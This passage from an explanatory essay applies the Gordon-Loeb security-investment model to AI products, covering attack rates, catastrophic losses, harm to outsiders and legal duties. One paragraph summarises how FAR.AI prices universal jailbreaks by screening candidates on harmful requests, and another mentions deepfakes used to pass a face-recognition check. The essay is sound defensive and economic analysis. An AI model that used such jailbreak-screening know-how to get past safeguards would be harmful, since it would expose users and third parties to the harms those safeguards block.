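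For two families of such curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. The proof is short for a defence in which each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the first dollar prevents x dollars of expected loss, the best spending is ln(x)/x of the total expected loss. This share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e (about 2.72). If x is 100, the share is only 4.6 percent, because a very effective defence doesn't need much money. If x is below 1, the company should spend nothing. For the email company, the ceiling is about $73,600 a month.

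It isn't always worth spending the most on the most vulnerable system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a made-up manufacturer with several databases worth $100 million each. A database with a 60 percent chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while one with an 80 percent chance gets only $3 million, because the example assumes that spending on the second reduces its risk faster and stops being worthwhile sooner.

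The 37 percent rule depends on the shape of the curve, which companies rarely know. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that satisfy the original conditions but justify spending nearly 50 percent of the expected loss. With one condition relaxed, the figure approaches 100 percent. These curves describe threats that a company can remove completely or almost completely for a fixed sum. If $190,000 of work would eliminate a $200,000 loss, and half the work would eliminate only about half of it, the company should spend the whole $190,000. Containment can work this way, since a payment limit gives little protection until it is fully enforced. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves describes any real defence.

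A product team can use the rule to catch extreme requests. Someone who asks for $150,000 a month to prevent $200,000 of losses should be able to explain why the defence would remove the threat and not just reduce it.

### Nobody knows the attack rate

All these calculations need the number of attacks, which companies mostly don't know, partly because successful prompt injections may leave no trace. Attacks also come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) points out that a newly discovered flaw attracts many attackers at once. In one of its simulations, each attack triggers 0.6 more on average, which raises a baseline of 27 attacks to a long-run average of 67.5. A company that measured its attack rate in a quiet month would budget for far too few attacks.

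The rate also depends on the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains. It finds that Gordon and Loeb's approach generally recommends too little spending, and that in some cases a defender should spend as much as the whole potential loss.

A company often doesn't need to know the exact rate. If the chatbot company believes that attempted harm is between $10,000 and $60,000 a month, the newer filter is worth its cost throughout that range and the older one never is. More research wouldn't change the company's decision, but it would help a company whose range includes a filter's break-even point.

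Raff and colleagues suggest thoroughly checking a random sample of a model's decisions to estimate a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If the retailer checks 300 lamp photos and finds no doctored ones, it can be about 95 percent confident that the share is below 1 percent. The true share could be higher if the checkers miss well-made fakes.

Companies can also estimate the attacker's costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI prices universal jailbreaks, assuming an attacker on a tight budget. The attacker tries each candidate on a few harmful requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred more. The price is lower when working jailbreaks are common and when they differ from one another. A company can compare that price with what an attacker stands to gain from its product. The comparison works for fraudsters, but much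 less well for people who attack for fun or copy a jailbreak that someone else paid to find.

### Rare, enormous losses

Average losses can obscure the risk of a single loss large enough to end the company. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 on the email agent costs $50 million instead of $20,000. The average loss per success rises by only about $5,000, so the monthly calculation hardly changes. But at ten successes a month, the company has about a 1.2 percent chance each year of losing $50 million, compared with about 0.12 percent with the hardened model. A company worth $20 million should give that difference much more weight than a comparison of average losses would.

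Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who obtained $77 million through a Chinese government tax office. They used stolen photos and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to pass a face-recognition check, then sent invoices under other people's names.

With this reasoning, fear of a catastrophe can justify any budget. A better method is to set a limit separately, such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss we can't survive", and look for the cheapest way to meet it, which often won't be a more robust model. Raff and colleagues would have had the tax office register people in person and give them cryptographic keys. The email company could cap the agent's payments, which would make the $50 million loss impossible instead of ten times less likely. Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk.

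### Harm to other people

If the email company loses $50 million but has only $20 million, customers and creditors bear the other $30 million. Outsiders bear part of many smaller losses too, and a company that counts only its own share will spend too little. Suppose the company bears a quarter of each $20,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. It then maximises its own profit on the Gordon-Loeb example's curve by spending about $12,400 a month instead of $34,700, which doubles the total remaining loss to about $89,400. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this underinvestment rational, since each company is doing what is best for itself.

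The gap is widest for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. The newer filter in the chatbot example costs $54,000 a year. If a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, the filter is worth its cost to society if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least about 1 in 18,500.

Even if a company agrees that outsiders' losses matter, it is hard to say how much it should pay to prevent them. A shop that spends $34,700 on hardening while its rival spends $12,400 has higher costs, and its customers can't see what the extra money buys. Hardening may also help outsiders less than it appears to if a jailbreaker can get the same help elsewhere. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* extends Gordon and Loeb's model to attackers who move on to someone else when a target hardens. When that happens, part of the loss the company avoids falls on another target.

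These are reasons to estimate outsiders' losses carefully, not to treat them as zero. The company can at least calculate the result with and without them. If it finds that hardening pays only when it counts customers' losses, its managers will know they are choosing whether to protect customers at the company's expense.

### Duties that no calculation can waive

Companies must comply with the EU's ban on intimate images even if safeguards cost more than the expected fine. Suppose a company estimates that its image generator has a 1 percent chance of a €35 million fine under the ban, an expected cost of €350,000, and that safeguards would cost €500,000. The company would expect to save money by taking the risk, but that comparison leaves out its legal obligation and the harm to victims.

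Cost-benefit analysis can have a place even where the law sets a duty, because many duties require only what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", and some, such as the security duty in the EU's privacy law, allow for cost. A company could defend its choice with a record showing that a stronger filter would have stopped two more attacks a year and blocked 60,000 honest customers. If the record shows only that the fix would have cost more than the victims lost, it would probably help the other side.

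The company should therefore rule out every option that breaks a legal duty before it compares costs. For the image generator, that rules out launching without safeguards. Comparing costs can still help the company choose between a €500,000 set of safeguards and an equally adequate one for €300,000, or decide that the product isn't worth launching.
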